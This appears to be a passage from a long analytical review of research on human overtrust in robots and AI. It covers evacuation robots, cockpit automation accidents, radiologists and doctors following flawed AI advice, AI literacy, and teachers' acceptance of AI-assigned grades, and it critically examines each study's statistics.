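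The earlier mistake also had a larger effect when there was a crowd. It reduced the share of participants who followed the leading robot by 15 percentage points without a crowd and 33 with one. A plausible reason is that people who doubt a robot tend to follow it anyway until they see somewhere else to go. However, Nayyar and Wagner did not test this interaction statistically. They gave only descriptive figures for the effect of the crowd, because its movement gave participants extra information about where to go.

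These results differ sharply from those of the staged fire, in which all 13 people who had seen the robot perform badly still followed it. Wagner argues that emergencies can trigger fight-or-flight responses that change how people decide, and that simulations may not. His group has tried to confirm simulation results with physical robots, with mixed success. But online participants also have no experimenter nearby and no robot in front of them, so fear is only one possible reason for the difference.

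A later physical study had a result much closer to that of the staged fire. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, some alone and some in groups. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95% followed. This shows that the high rate of following in 2016 was not a fluke of one small sample, but it is weaker evidence of overtrust, because following a robot to a working exit is a mistake only if another way out is clearly better.

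### Whether human likeness increases overtrust

Designers often give robots faces, voices and gestures, which can lead people to anthropomorphise them, or attribute human qualities to them. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard recommend avoiding such features in at least some robots. They argue that a false sense of familiarity makes people expect human-like responses that the machine cannot give. For example, someone may assume that a care robot with a concerned expression will notice when a patient is in pain.

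Aroyo and colleagues consider this advice too simple, because people overtrust robots for different reasons. A person who credits a robot with good intentions will probably do so more if it has a friendly face. But another person may overtrust a robot because they think machines are objective and never make mistakes. Human-like features could lower expectations from the start, and might remind that person that the robot can err, as people do. Aroyo and colleagues add that a robot that makes eye contact could direct people's attention to useful things around them, such as exit signs. This might have helped in the staged fire, where the robot seems to have drawn attention away from such things.

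Faith in machines seems to be a source of overtrust. Some participants in the staged fire said that nobody could program a robot to lead people astray, a belief that has little to do with friendliness. People can also expect too much of a device with no face or voice. In a survey reported in Wagner's slides, 55% of parents whose children had mobility disorders expected their child to climb, jump or run while wearing a robotic exoskeleton.

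Direct tests suggest that human likeness increases trust somewhat. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and then gave them a robot's advice. In the first experiment, a robot in the room influenced people no more than the same kind of robot on a screen. In the second, people trusted the most human-like virtual robot modestly more than the least human-like one.

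The robot's unreliable advice made participants' choices much less accurate, whatever the robot looked like. UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* reports that their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but their final choices, made after the robot's advice, were right only about 50% of the time. Nobody told them whether they had chosen correctly, so they could not learn that the advice was poor. They had seen pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and interviews suggested that they took the task seriously. This makes it less likely that they followed the robot because nothing was at stake, although they still knew that nobody would die.

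UC Merced reports that people in Holbrook's virtual-reality work were also significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots. These findings support the case against human-like design, but they do not refute the argument of Aroyo and colleagues, because an average increase in trust could hide a decrease among people who started out thinking that machines never fail. To test this, researchers would need to measure that belief first and then compare how human likeness affects people who hold it and people who don't.

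Human-like behaviour after a failure raises a similar problem. An apology from a robot can restore people's trust, although a reminder that the robot can make mistakes ought to make them more careful. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), thirty people worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work, one delivering foam bricks and the other counting the remaining stock. Participants' trust fell sharply when the robot failed. The robot then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance, which restored 44% of the lost trust in the delivery task and 38% in the counting task.

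After the apology, trust recovered mostly on questions about how the robot interacted and communicated, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. The apology had not made the robot any better at fetching or counting bricks. If the failure was a rare accident, the apology may have brought trust back to the right level, but if the robot often fails, the apology encouraged people to overtrust it.

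The timing of a robot's apology also affects whether people trust it. In simulated evacuations described in Wagner's slides, a robot took a roundabout route, then apologised, promised to do better or gave some other reason to trust it. About 23% of people trusted the robot when the message came soon after the mistake, and about 70% did when it came just before they had to choose an exit, although the robot had performed equally badly in both cases. A designer can therefore greatly increase compliance by timing a message well, whether or not the robot is reliable.

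Designers may have good reasons to make robots that invite trust. Wagner recommends that evacuation robots act as authority figures, because people often hesitate to leave a burning building. He also says that nobody should deploy such a robot without reasonable assurance that it will do no harm. This assurance is necessary because the features that get people moving will work just as well when the robot is wrong.

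### Explanations

Many researchers hope that explanations will help people decide when to trust a system. An explanation can do this if it reveals something the user can check, but it can also simply sound convincing.

*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used the simulated office again. The robot had taken a roundabout route, and a crowd ran the other way. The study compared four messages from the robot, each shown to about 60 people, with the earlier result for a robot that gave no message.

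| The robot's message | Percentage who followed |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Asks people to follow it | 22 |
| "because I am a robot" | 25 |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 32 |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 44 |

The third message is phrased as an explanation but gives no useful information. People were about twice as likely to follow the robot with this message as with no message, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the study is only suggestive evidence that empty explanations work. The last two messages did significantly increase how often people followed the robot, compared with no message. A much longer explanation, which described the robot's camera and its knowledge of the building, persuaded no more people than a short one and added about 7.5 seconds to the evacuation.

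The most effective message was also misleading, because it described the robot's exit as the closest when both exits were the same distance away. Participants could not see either exit and had no time to compare them, so they had to judge the claim by how plausible it sounded from a robot that had just circled some cubicles.

Radiologists have more to check an explanation against. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked alone, and the other three saw diagnoses from GPT-4, an older language model. Of these three, one saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses ranked by likelihood with a short justification for each, and the third saw the model's step-by-step reasoning.

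Seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. Seeing a single diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses made no significant difference. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong answer in 30% of cases, about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis (25% to 31%). Those who saw the list gave the model's wrong first choice in 63% of cases when its explanation was correct and in 80% when the explanation was also wrong.

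The result for the list is surprising, because doctors routinely consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps giving five diagnoses with reasons made the model look thorough, so its first choice seemed more reliable than it was. But the model's first choice was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list, compared with five for the single diagnosis and four for the step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists therefore faced different errors in each format, some of which may have been harder to spot. Their results also include mistakes they would have made without the model.

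Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Their figures support this only weakly, since radiologists who saw the reasoning matched the model's wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw almost no explanation. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this, but it had no significant effect in cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

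### Displayed confidence and deciding first

Robinette told R&D World that robots need to be able to tell people when not to trust them. A system can do this by displaying its confidence in each output, which helps people choose which outputs to check in a way that a general warning about errors cannot. Suppose 20 of a system's 100 outputs are wrong, and it marks 30 as uncertain, including 15 of the wrong ones. A user who checks those 30 can catch up to 15 errors, while checking 30 at random would catch about six.

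The same marks can cause overtrust. The 70 unmarked outputs still include five errors, and the user now has a reason not to look for them. If the system is often wrong when it is confident, its marks draw attention away from the errors that matter most. A displayed confidence of 90% is useful only if about nine in ten such outputs are right, and most users cannot check this.

A different approach is to make people decide before they see the system's output. They can then compare it with their own answer, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. But people may still abandon a good answer. Participants in the simulated strike decisions chose first and still became much less accurate after seeing the robot's advice. The task was deliberately uncertain, so they may have had little confidence in their first choice. Researchers would need a comparison group that saw the advice straight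 away to know whether deciding first had helped.

### Alarms and cockpit design

Accidents in which a cockpit's design misled airline pilots show that even extensive training on a system does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues compare the approaches of the two largest makers of passenger aircraft. Airbus sets hard limits on what a pilot can make the aircraft do, so that a mistaken command cannot damage it or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them override the automation. Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither philosophy is inherently better. They conclude that problems arise when a manufacturer departs from its own philosophy or does not explain a change.

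Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ice caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and did not recover. The stall warning sounded, but so many other alerts appeared that the crew had great difficulty recognising what was happening.

The autopilot was no longer flying the aircraft, and the crew failed to act on a correct warning, which is under-reliance, so this was not simply overtrust in the autopilot. Overtrust may have contributed much earlier, however. Kahn and colleagues report a concern that Airbus's protections had made pilots too dependent on automation and eroded their flying skills. A pilot whose aircraft almost never stalls gets little practice in recognising a stall. A single accident cannot show how much this mattered compared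 with the confusing alerts.

Each warning may be justified on its own, but a pilot can attend to only a few at a time, and each additional one makes the most important harder to pick out. Designers who add a warning for every possible failure can leave the crew less informed when several things fail at once.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had a different cause. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. A third flight narrowly avoided crashing. Investigators traced all three incidents to MCAS, new software meant to keep the aircraft stable and prevent stalls. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not told them enough about it. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may have broken one of Boeing's own principles, which is to design for what pilots already know from training and experience.

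The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilots on the three flights responded in different ways, none of which matched the assumptions Boeing had used to classify the hazard of an unintended MCAS activation. Boeing had placed too much confidence in its assumptions about how pilots would behave. The pilots could hardly have overtrusted MCAS, because they knew so little about the software.

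Such an assumption can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a manufacturer expects pilots to correct 99 out of 100 unintended activations, but they correct only 90. Even if the software fails as often as its designers predicted, there will be ten accidents per 100 activations instead of the one the manufacturer expected.

How to prevent another accident depends on whether people overtrusted the system or lacked information about it. People who overtrust a system may need a clearer view of its limits or a reason to check it. Telling the 737 MAX pilots to be more sceptical of automation would have done little good unless they also knew about MCAS and how to override it. Boeing needed to test how real crews responded to an unexpected MCAS activation before relying on them as a safeguard.

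## How expertise and knowledge of AI change reliance

People can have different kinds of experience, so there is little reason to expect all experienced people to rely on diagnostic software in the same way. A radiologist with 20 years' experience knows a great deal about scans but may know nothing about how the software works, while a machine-learning engineer may understand the software but could not read the scan. A technician who has run the program every day for a year may lack both kinds of knowledge but has seen thousands of its outputs.

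Domain expertise, general knowledge of AI and practice with one system affect the checking condition differently. Domain expertise, or skill in the task itself, raises the chance that a check finds an error (*d*) and often makes the check quicker (lowering *c*). General knowledge of AI mainly changes a person's estimate of how likely an error is (*p*) before they have seen the system work. Practice with the system then revises that estimate, and can push it too low if errors go unnoticed.

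### Experience in the task

Some of the most detailed evidence on domain expertise comes from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was an AI system, though the researchers had only simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

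| Percentage of mammograms rated correctly | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Even so, they got more than half of these mammograms wrong. Experts in other fields also miss an AI's errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts corrected unfairly harsh grades less fully when told that an AI had given them.

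The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions, but every group departed from right suggestions about equally often, in 18% to 20% of cases. Experience therefore seems to have helped radiologists tell good advice from bad, rather than simply making them distrust all of it.

The size of the effect is less certain. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged having no comparison with radiologists working without AI. The two columns of the table also cover different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. If they were, the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm the suggestions did, because some radiologists would have made the same mistakes alone.

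A system that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases is also far worse than one a hospital would knowingly use. If the system were wrong in only one case in 40 and the percentages in the table stayed the same, the very experienced radiologists would rate 81.4% of mammograms correctly and the inexperienced ones 78.2%. That gap is about three points, compared with almost ten when the system is wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A department that tracked only average accuracy could easily fail to notice that its junior staff were missing most of the system's errors.

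*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller study than the mammography experiment, but it includes the comparison with unaided work that the experiment lacked. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, once with commercial detection software and once without, at least four weeks apart. The researchers chose the scans so that half contained a false alarm, where the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel.

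Without the software, the three inexperienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of their ratings of the places where it raised false alarms, the same percentage as for the three very experienced ones. With the false alarms, the figure fell to 23.3% among the inexperienced radiologists and did not change among the very experienced. Among the moderately experienced, it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which was not a statistically significant change. The inexperienced radiologists also recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the false alarms and nine times without them.

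The matching figures without the software suggest that experts reach the right answer more often and also keep it when a machine disagrees. One plausible reason is that an inexperienced radiologist may not notice a vessel loop until the software marks it, and then cannot say why it is not an aneurysm. A specialist has seen many such loops and can tell them from aneurysms. But Kim and colleagues did not establish this explanation, and with three radiologists in each group, one unusual person could account for much of a result.

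The inexperienced radiologists' readiness to follow the software also helped them find many more aneurysms. They found 69% on their own and all of them with the software, while the very experienced group improved only from 94% to 97%. Whether the inexperienced radiologists relied on it too much therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss an aneurysm than to order an unnecessary scan. The deliberately high number of false alarms makes their reliance look more harmful than it would be in ordinary practice.

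A radiologist who recommends another scan may still doubt the software's finding. Kim and colleagues report that two participants would feel compelled to follow up such findings for legal reasons. Faster reading with AI is also not necessarily careless. The very experienced radiologists cut their average reading time from 154 seconds to 118 with the software but were no more likely to accept its false alarms.

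### Experts who reject good advice

A professional background can lower reliance on AI without improving a person's judgement. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. They set the AI's accuracy at 80%, so a participant who accepted all its verdicts would score 80%.

| Percentage | Tutors | Others |
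|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 69.6 | 71.4 |
| Correct with the AI's verdict | 70.3 | 74.2 |
| Wrong when the AI's verdict was wrong | 66.0 | 75.5 |

Tutors were less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes, but judging from the scores, they also rejected about 21% of its correct verdicts, compared with about 13% for the other participants. As a result, they gained almost nothing from the AI. The difference in overall accuracy between the two groups was not quite significant when participants saw only a verdict, but it was significant across the whole experiment, which also included versions with explanations and one without AI.

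The tutors' training may have made them more willing to disagree with the AI, but without it they did no better at this task than people recruited online, so they had no extra skill for spotting the AI's errors. The very experienced radiologists did have such a skill. A job title is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can supervise a system. An employer would learn more by testing how well that person does the task alone and which of the system's errors they catch.

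Doctors can also fail to benefit from a system that outperforms them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, discusses a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it had a median of 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or they may have asked the model poor questions. The trial tested neither explanation.

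### General knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) proposed that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, while people who know a little would overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much. People who know a lot would fall somewhere in between. The predicted overreliance is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little knowledge of a subject to overestimate how much they know.

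To test this, the researchers surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, which is too few countries to show much about why they differ. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds under time pressure, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

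Horowitz and Kahn measured familiarity by asking whether people had heard or read about AI, knowledge with two quiz questions, and experience by asking about programming and use of AI applications. They estimated how often people changed their answers after getting advice from the AI.

| Estimated percentage of answers changed | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19 | 29 | 22 |
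| Knowledge | 22 | 25 | 16 |
| Experience | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| All three combined | 20 | 25 | 16 |

The estimates rise and then fall on every measure, as predicted. But some changes replace a wrong answer with a right one, so the share of answers changed does not measure over-reliance. Suppose first answers and the AI's advice are each right half the time, which is roughly what the practice scores and the random assignment suggest. The advice would then contradict the first answer in half of the rounds and be right in half of those. Someone with perfect judgment would change 25% of answers, and so would someone who tossed a coin whenever the AI disagreed, although half of the coin-tosser's changes would be mistakes. The peak of 29% therefore does not show that people with some familiarity with AI trusted it too much.

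The falling part of the curve is also based on relatively few people. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, and most people scored near the bottom of the combined scale. The equation used for the estimates allows for a single rise and fall, so the many people with low scores influence the estimate for the few with high scores. However, the raw averages on the combined scale also rose and then fell before levelling out, so the equation did not create the pattern by itself. Knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so those who knew more may differ in other ways that affect how they take advice.

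An appendix reports that, among people who had done poorly in the practice rounds, the share of changed answers that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This suggests that those with more AI background were better at choosing when to follow the AI. The result leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it does not measure how often people accepted wrong advice.

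### Cadets and wrong advice

A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), looked directly at wrong advice. It gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The error analysis used only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

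After adjusting for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin estimated that civilians followed wrong AI advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. A person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The analysis tested only for a steady increase or decrease with AI background, so it could have missed a rise followed by a fall. Still, the best direct test provides no evidence that knowing a little about AI makes people accept more of its errors.

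The study cannot establish whether the cadets made fewer errors because they had learnt about AI as part of their education. They also took the test three years later than the civilians, after chatbots had become common, and they were training for a career in which they might have to identify real aircraft. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, and perhaps they took the task more seriously. The study adjusted for practice scores, but this does not remove every difference in skill or effort.

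Cadets also paid more attention than comparable civilians to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with "extensive testing and training" as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. Testing made little difference to the civilians. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible outside an experiment, but here it could not improve anyone's score because the experimenters had made the advice equally likely to be right in both cases.

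### Training doctors about AI

Teaching people about AI is an obvious remedy for overtrust. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether doctors with such training would still follow bad advice. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

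Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration on Veeva, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle, but trained doctors should have been able to identify them.

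Doctors given unchanged advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. These averages include the three patients for whom neither group's advice contained a planted error. If the errors affected only the other three, they lowered reasoning scores on those patients by about 28 points.

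The doctors were free to ignore the model, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. So people may follow a language model even when they know it can be wrong and have the medical skill to recognise its errors.

It is less clear how much the flawed advice harmed the doctors, because no group worked without AI. The results are consistent with the doctors scoring 75% on their own, in which case the good advice raised their scores by about ten points and the flawed advice did very little harm. They are also consistent with an unaided score of 85%, which would mean that the good advice did not help and the flawed advice lowered scores by about 12 points.

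The trial also provides little evidence about whether the training helped, since every doctor had taken the course. As Sánchez points out, the training did not prevent the problem, but it may still have had some effect. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning doctors to take the course or not, then giving some of each group flawed advice.

The researchers themselves wrote the errors into the model's recommendations, so the model's age matters less than it might seem. A newer model would probably make fewer errors of its own, but doctors would still have to catch the rest, which might be harder if they had become used to seeing none.

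Knowledge of AI may also address only part of the problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. A course on the weaknesses of language models might not help someone who has trouble judging advice from any source.

### Warnings about particular cases

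General training teaches doctors that some recommendations are wrong, but not which ones. Qazi and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. The trial's registration on ClinicalTrialsFinder required at least ten hours of training, half the length of the earlier course.

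All the doctors saw recommendations for six patients, and the recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. One group also received a nudge, which consisted of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour. The ratings and colours were based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

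Because both groups had AI training, the result suggests that trained doctors still benefit from help deciding where to look. But the trial did not test the two parts separately, so it cannot show how much the traffic light contributed.

Doctors may also have avoided errors by trusting the traffic light instead of thinking harder about the patient. That would still have improved their scores in this study, but it would move the problem of overtrust from the recommendations to the traffic light. The researchers had planted the errors in the recommendations, and other models may detect planted errors easily. Errors that language models make by themselves could be harder to detect, because models trained on similar material may share them, and the light would be green if all three models made the same mistake.

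### When expertise protects

Expertise protects people best when they can recognise an error and something prompts them to look for it. When software raises a false alarm on a brain scan, it marks the place to check, and a specialist can recognise the mistake. When a system misses something, no mark prompts a closer look, so even a highly skilled person may not notice the error.

In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten professional readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. With AI, they were also less likely to look at these cancers and spent less time looking at them. The study was small and included many more AI errors than readers would see in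 practice. But the readers had found many of the same cancers without AI, so a lack of skill cannot explain the whole drop.

Extra medical knowledge would probably help these readers little unless it changed how they searched. They might do better if they examined the whole image before seeing the AI's marks. Kim and colleagues instead told their radiologists to look at the software's marks first. Many of those radiologists also assumed that a commercial product was designed to miss very little, so they worried little about missed aneurysms. Knowing the product's actual miss rate would help them more than a general course on AI.

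Practice with the system is unlikely to teach experts how often it misses things unless somebody tells them what it missed. Experts easily notice false alarms, so they may come to think the software is overcautious, even though it also misses things they never see. Several of these experiments began with cases in which the AI was always right, as a demonstration or short trial of a product might. People who learn about a system from such cases gain experience of it without learning when it fails.

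Long use of a system may weaken the expertise that people need to supervise it. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopy. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Differences between the patients or the seasons could explain some of this drop. But if the doctors did lose skill, hospitals cannot assume that experienced staff will remain as good at catching the AI's errors as they were when the system arrived.

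## How attitudes and self-confidence change reliance

Two radiologists with the same training may treat the same software differently because one expects new technology to work and the other distrusts it after hearing many stories of failure. They may also differ in how much they trust their own reading of a scan when the software disagrees.

### Dispositions, trust and self-confidence

*More Than a Feeling*, a study of trust in a service robot, uses a common definition of the propensity to trust automation as a person's overall tendency to trust machines, whatever the context or system. Trust in a particular system is narrower and changes as the person uses it. Self-confidence here means the belief that one can do the task well without help. *Trust in Automation: Integrating Empirical Evidence on Factors That Influence Trust*, a review of 127 studies, also separates the trust people bring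 with them from the trust they learn, and adds situational trust, which varies with the circumstances.

A favourable attitude to machines in general, trust in a particular system and low self-confidence can each lead someone to accept a wrong output. A person who likes machines in general may start with a low estimate of the error rate (*p* in the checking condition) and accept a bad answer from a system they have never used. Someone who is wary of machines may still trust a particular one after months of good results. A person with little self-confidence may notice that an output looks odd but assume that they are mistaken. They may also doubt that they would recognise an error (*d*), which makes checking seem pointless.

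Researchers measure these attitudes with different questionnaires, and *Can I get a second opinion?*, a thesis on automation in medical screening, includes several common ones. A propensity-to-trust questionnaire and a "complacency potential" scale measure general attitudes to automation, a trust checklist measures attitudes to the system being used, and a self-efficacy scale measures people's belief in their own abilities. The self-efficacy scale is general, so a person could score high on it and still feel unsure about reading an X-ray.

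A study that measures trust only at the end of a task cannot show whether people arrived with that trust or acquired it during the task. In *Not all trust is created equal*, Merritt and Ilgen (2008) asked students the same trust questions before and after they used an automated screener to help them search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. The earlier answers measured dispositional trust, and the later ones measured trust based on experience.

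People also differ in how their trust changes over time. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, gave 130 people a surveillance task with an automated threat detector and found three distinct patterns, which an average across all participants would hide.

### Attitudes to AI and missed errors

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether people who like AI miss more of its mistakes. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables from companies' greenhouse-gas reports. Each table came with a figure that the researchers had prepared themselves but presented as extracted from the table by an AI. Participants had to accept the figure or mark it as wrong.

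Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Only some participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half of the participants could earn a £0.75 bonus, on top of their basic pay of £1.95, by finishing in the most accurate 10%. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had wrong figures.

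A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation, in what seemed to be an unrelated survey. Those more favourable to AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics marked more figures as wrong, including some that were right. The link between attitudes and accuracy remained after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

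The sceptics' higher accuracy depends partly on how often the supposed AI was wrong. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose a sceptic catches 70% of wrong figures and accepts 75% of right ones, while an enthusiast catches 60% and accepts 85%. If four in seven figures are wrong, the sceptic judges 72% of all figures correctly and the enthusiast 71%. If only one in ten is wrong, the sceptic scores 74.5% and the enthusiast 82.5%. The sceptic would still catch more errors, but would also reject many more correct figures.

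Beck and colleagues measured attitudes rather than assigning them, so the study cannot show that liking AI makes people miss errors. Sceptics may be more careful, or better at reading tables. Skill mattered in this task, since participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, such as two confused digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

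Researchers have to change people's attitudes to find out whether those attitudes cause over-reliance. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) comes closer to doing so by comparing people who were told about possible errors with people who were not. In one experiment, 93% of the informed group reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of the uninformed group. Participants who accepted more of the biased advice were also more likely to trust AI in health care (*r* = 0.35), but this is another correlation, and it accounts for only about 12% of the variation.

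### Early errors, pay and the effort of correcting

Seeing three wrong figures at the start did not make participants in Beck and colleagues' study more careful later. They may have held beliefs about AI too firm for three examples to change, or they may have judged each table separately. They also had to find the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them had no reason to lose confidence.

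The bonus had no clear effect either. It was small, and nine in ten participants were certain to miss out on it. Money also cannot help people who are already trying their best but do not understand the rules for emissions reporting.

Participants who had to type in a correct value marked fewer of the AI's figures as wrong than those who only had to mark an error. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and the statistical models showed no difference. The extra effort seems to have discouraged people from disagreeing with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Looking for the right value may also have shown some people that the AI's figure was correct.

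Beck and colleagues put this more strongly in the abstract of their 2025 preprint. They write that requiring corrections reduced engagement and made people more inclined to accept errors, but don't mention that accuracy did not fall. They also describe AI enthusiasts as showing "dangerous overreliance". The abstract of the 2026 journal version drops the remark about engagement and the word "dangerous", but still omits the accuracy result. A reader of either abstract could easily conclude that the requirement made people worse at the task. The requirement would do harm mainly where accepting an error is much worse than raising a false alarm.

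### Teachers who distrust AI but accept its grades

People can over-rely on AI without liking it. In the grading experiment mentioned earlier, Goulas and colleagues asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of work in their own subject. The work came with a checklist marking each of the five answers right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had.

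The grade was always 5. This was too harsh for work with four right answers, which deserved an 8, and too lenient for work with one right answer, which deserved a 2. Each teacher saw one of the two, and the researchers then measured how far the teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

| Average distance from the fair grade, in points | Colleague's grade | AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh grade | 1.4 | 1.6 |
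| Lenient grade | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the grade was harsh, the remaining error was 22% (0.30 points) larger with the AI label after adjustment for differences between the teachers, and about 14% (0.20 points) larger without it. For lenient grades, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41 points) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. A separate test did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and lenient grades.

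Teachers also left much of the error uncorrected when they thought a colleague had made it. The harsh grade was three points too low, and after review the teachers' grades were still 1.4 points away from the fair grade on average. So most of the remaining error had little to do with AI. Some of it probably arose because seeing any grade first influenced the teachers' own, but the size of that effect can't be determined without a group that saw no grade.

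### Perceived competence and accountability

Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted the AI's harsh grades because they saw it as competent and accountable. After grading, the teachers rated the supposed grader on five qualities. The researchers estimate that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh grades, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because they overlap. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, explains in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people see strictness as a sign of competence but do not give a lenient AI the same credit.

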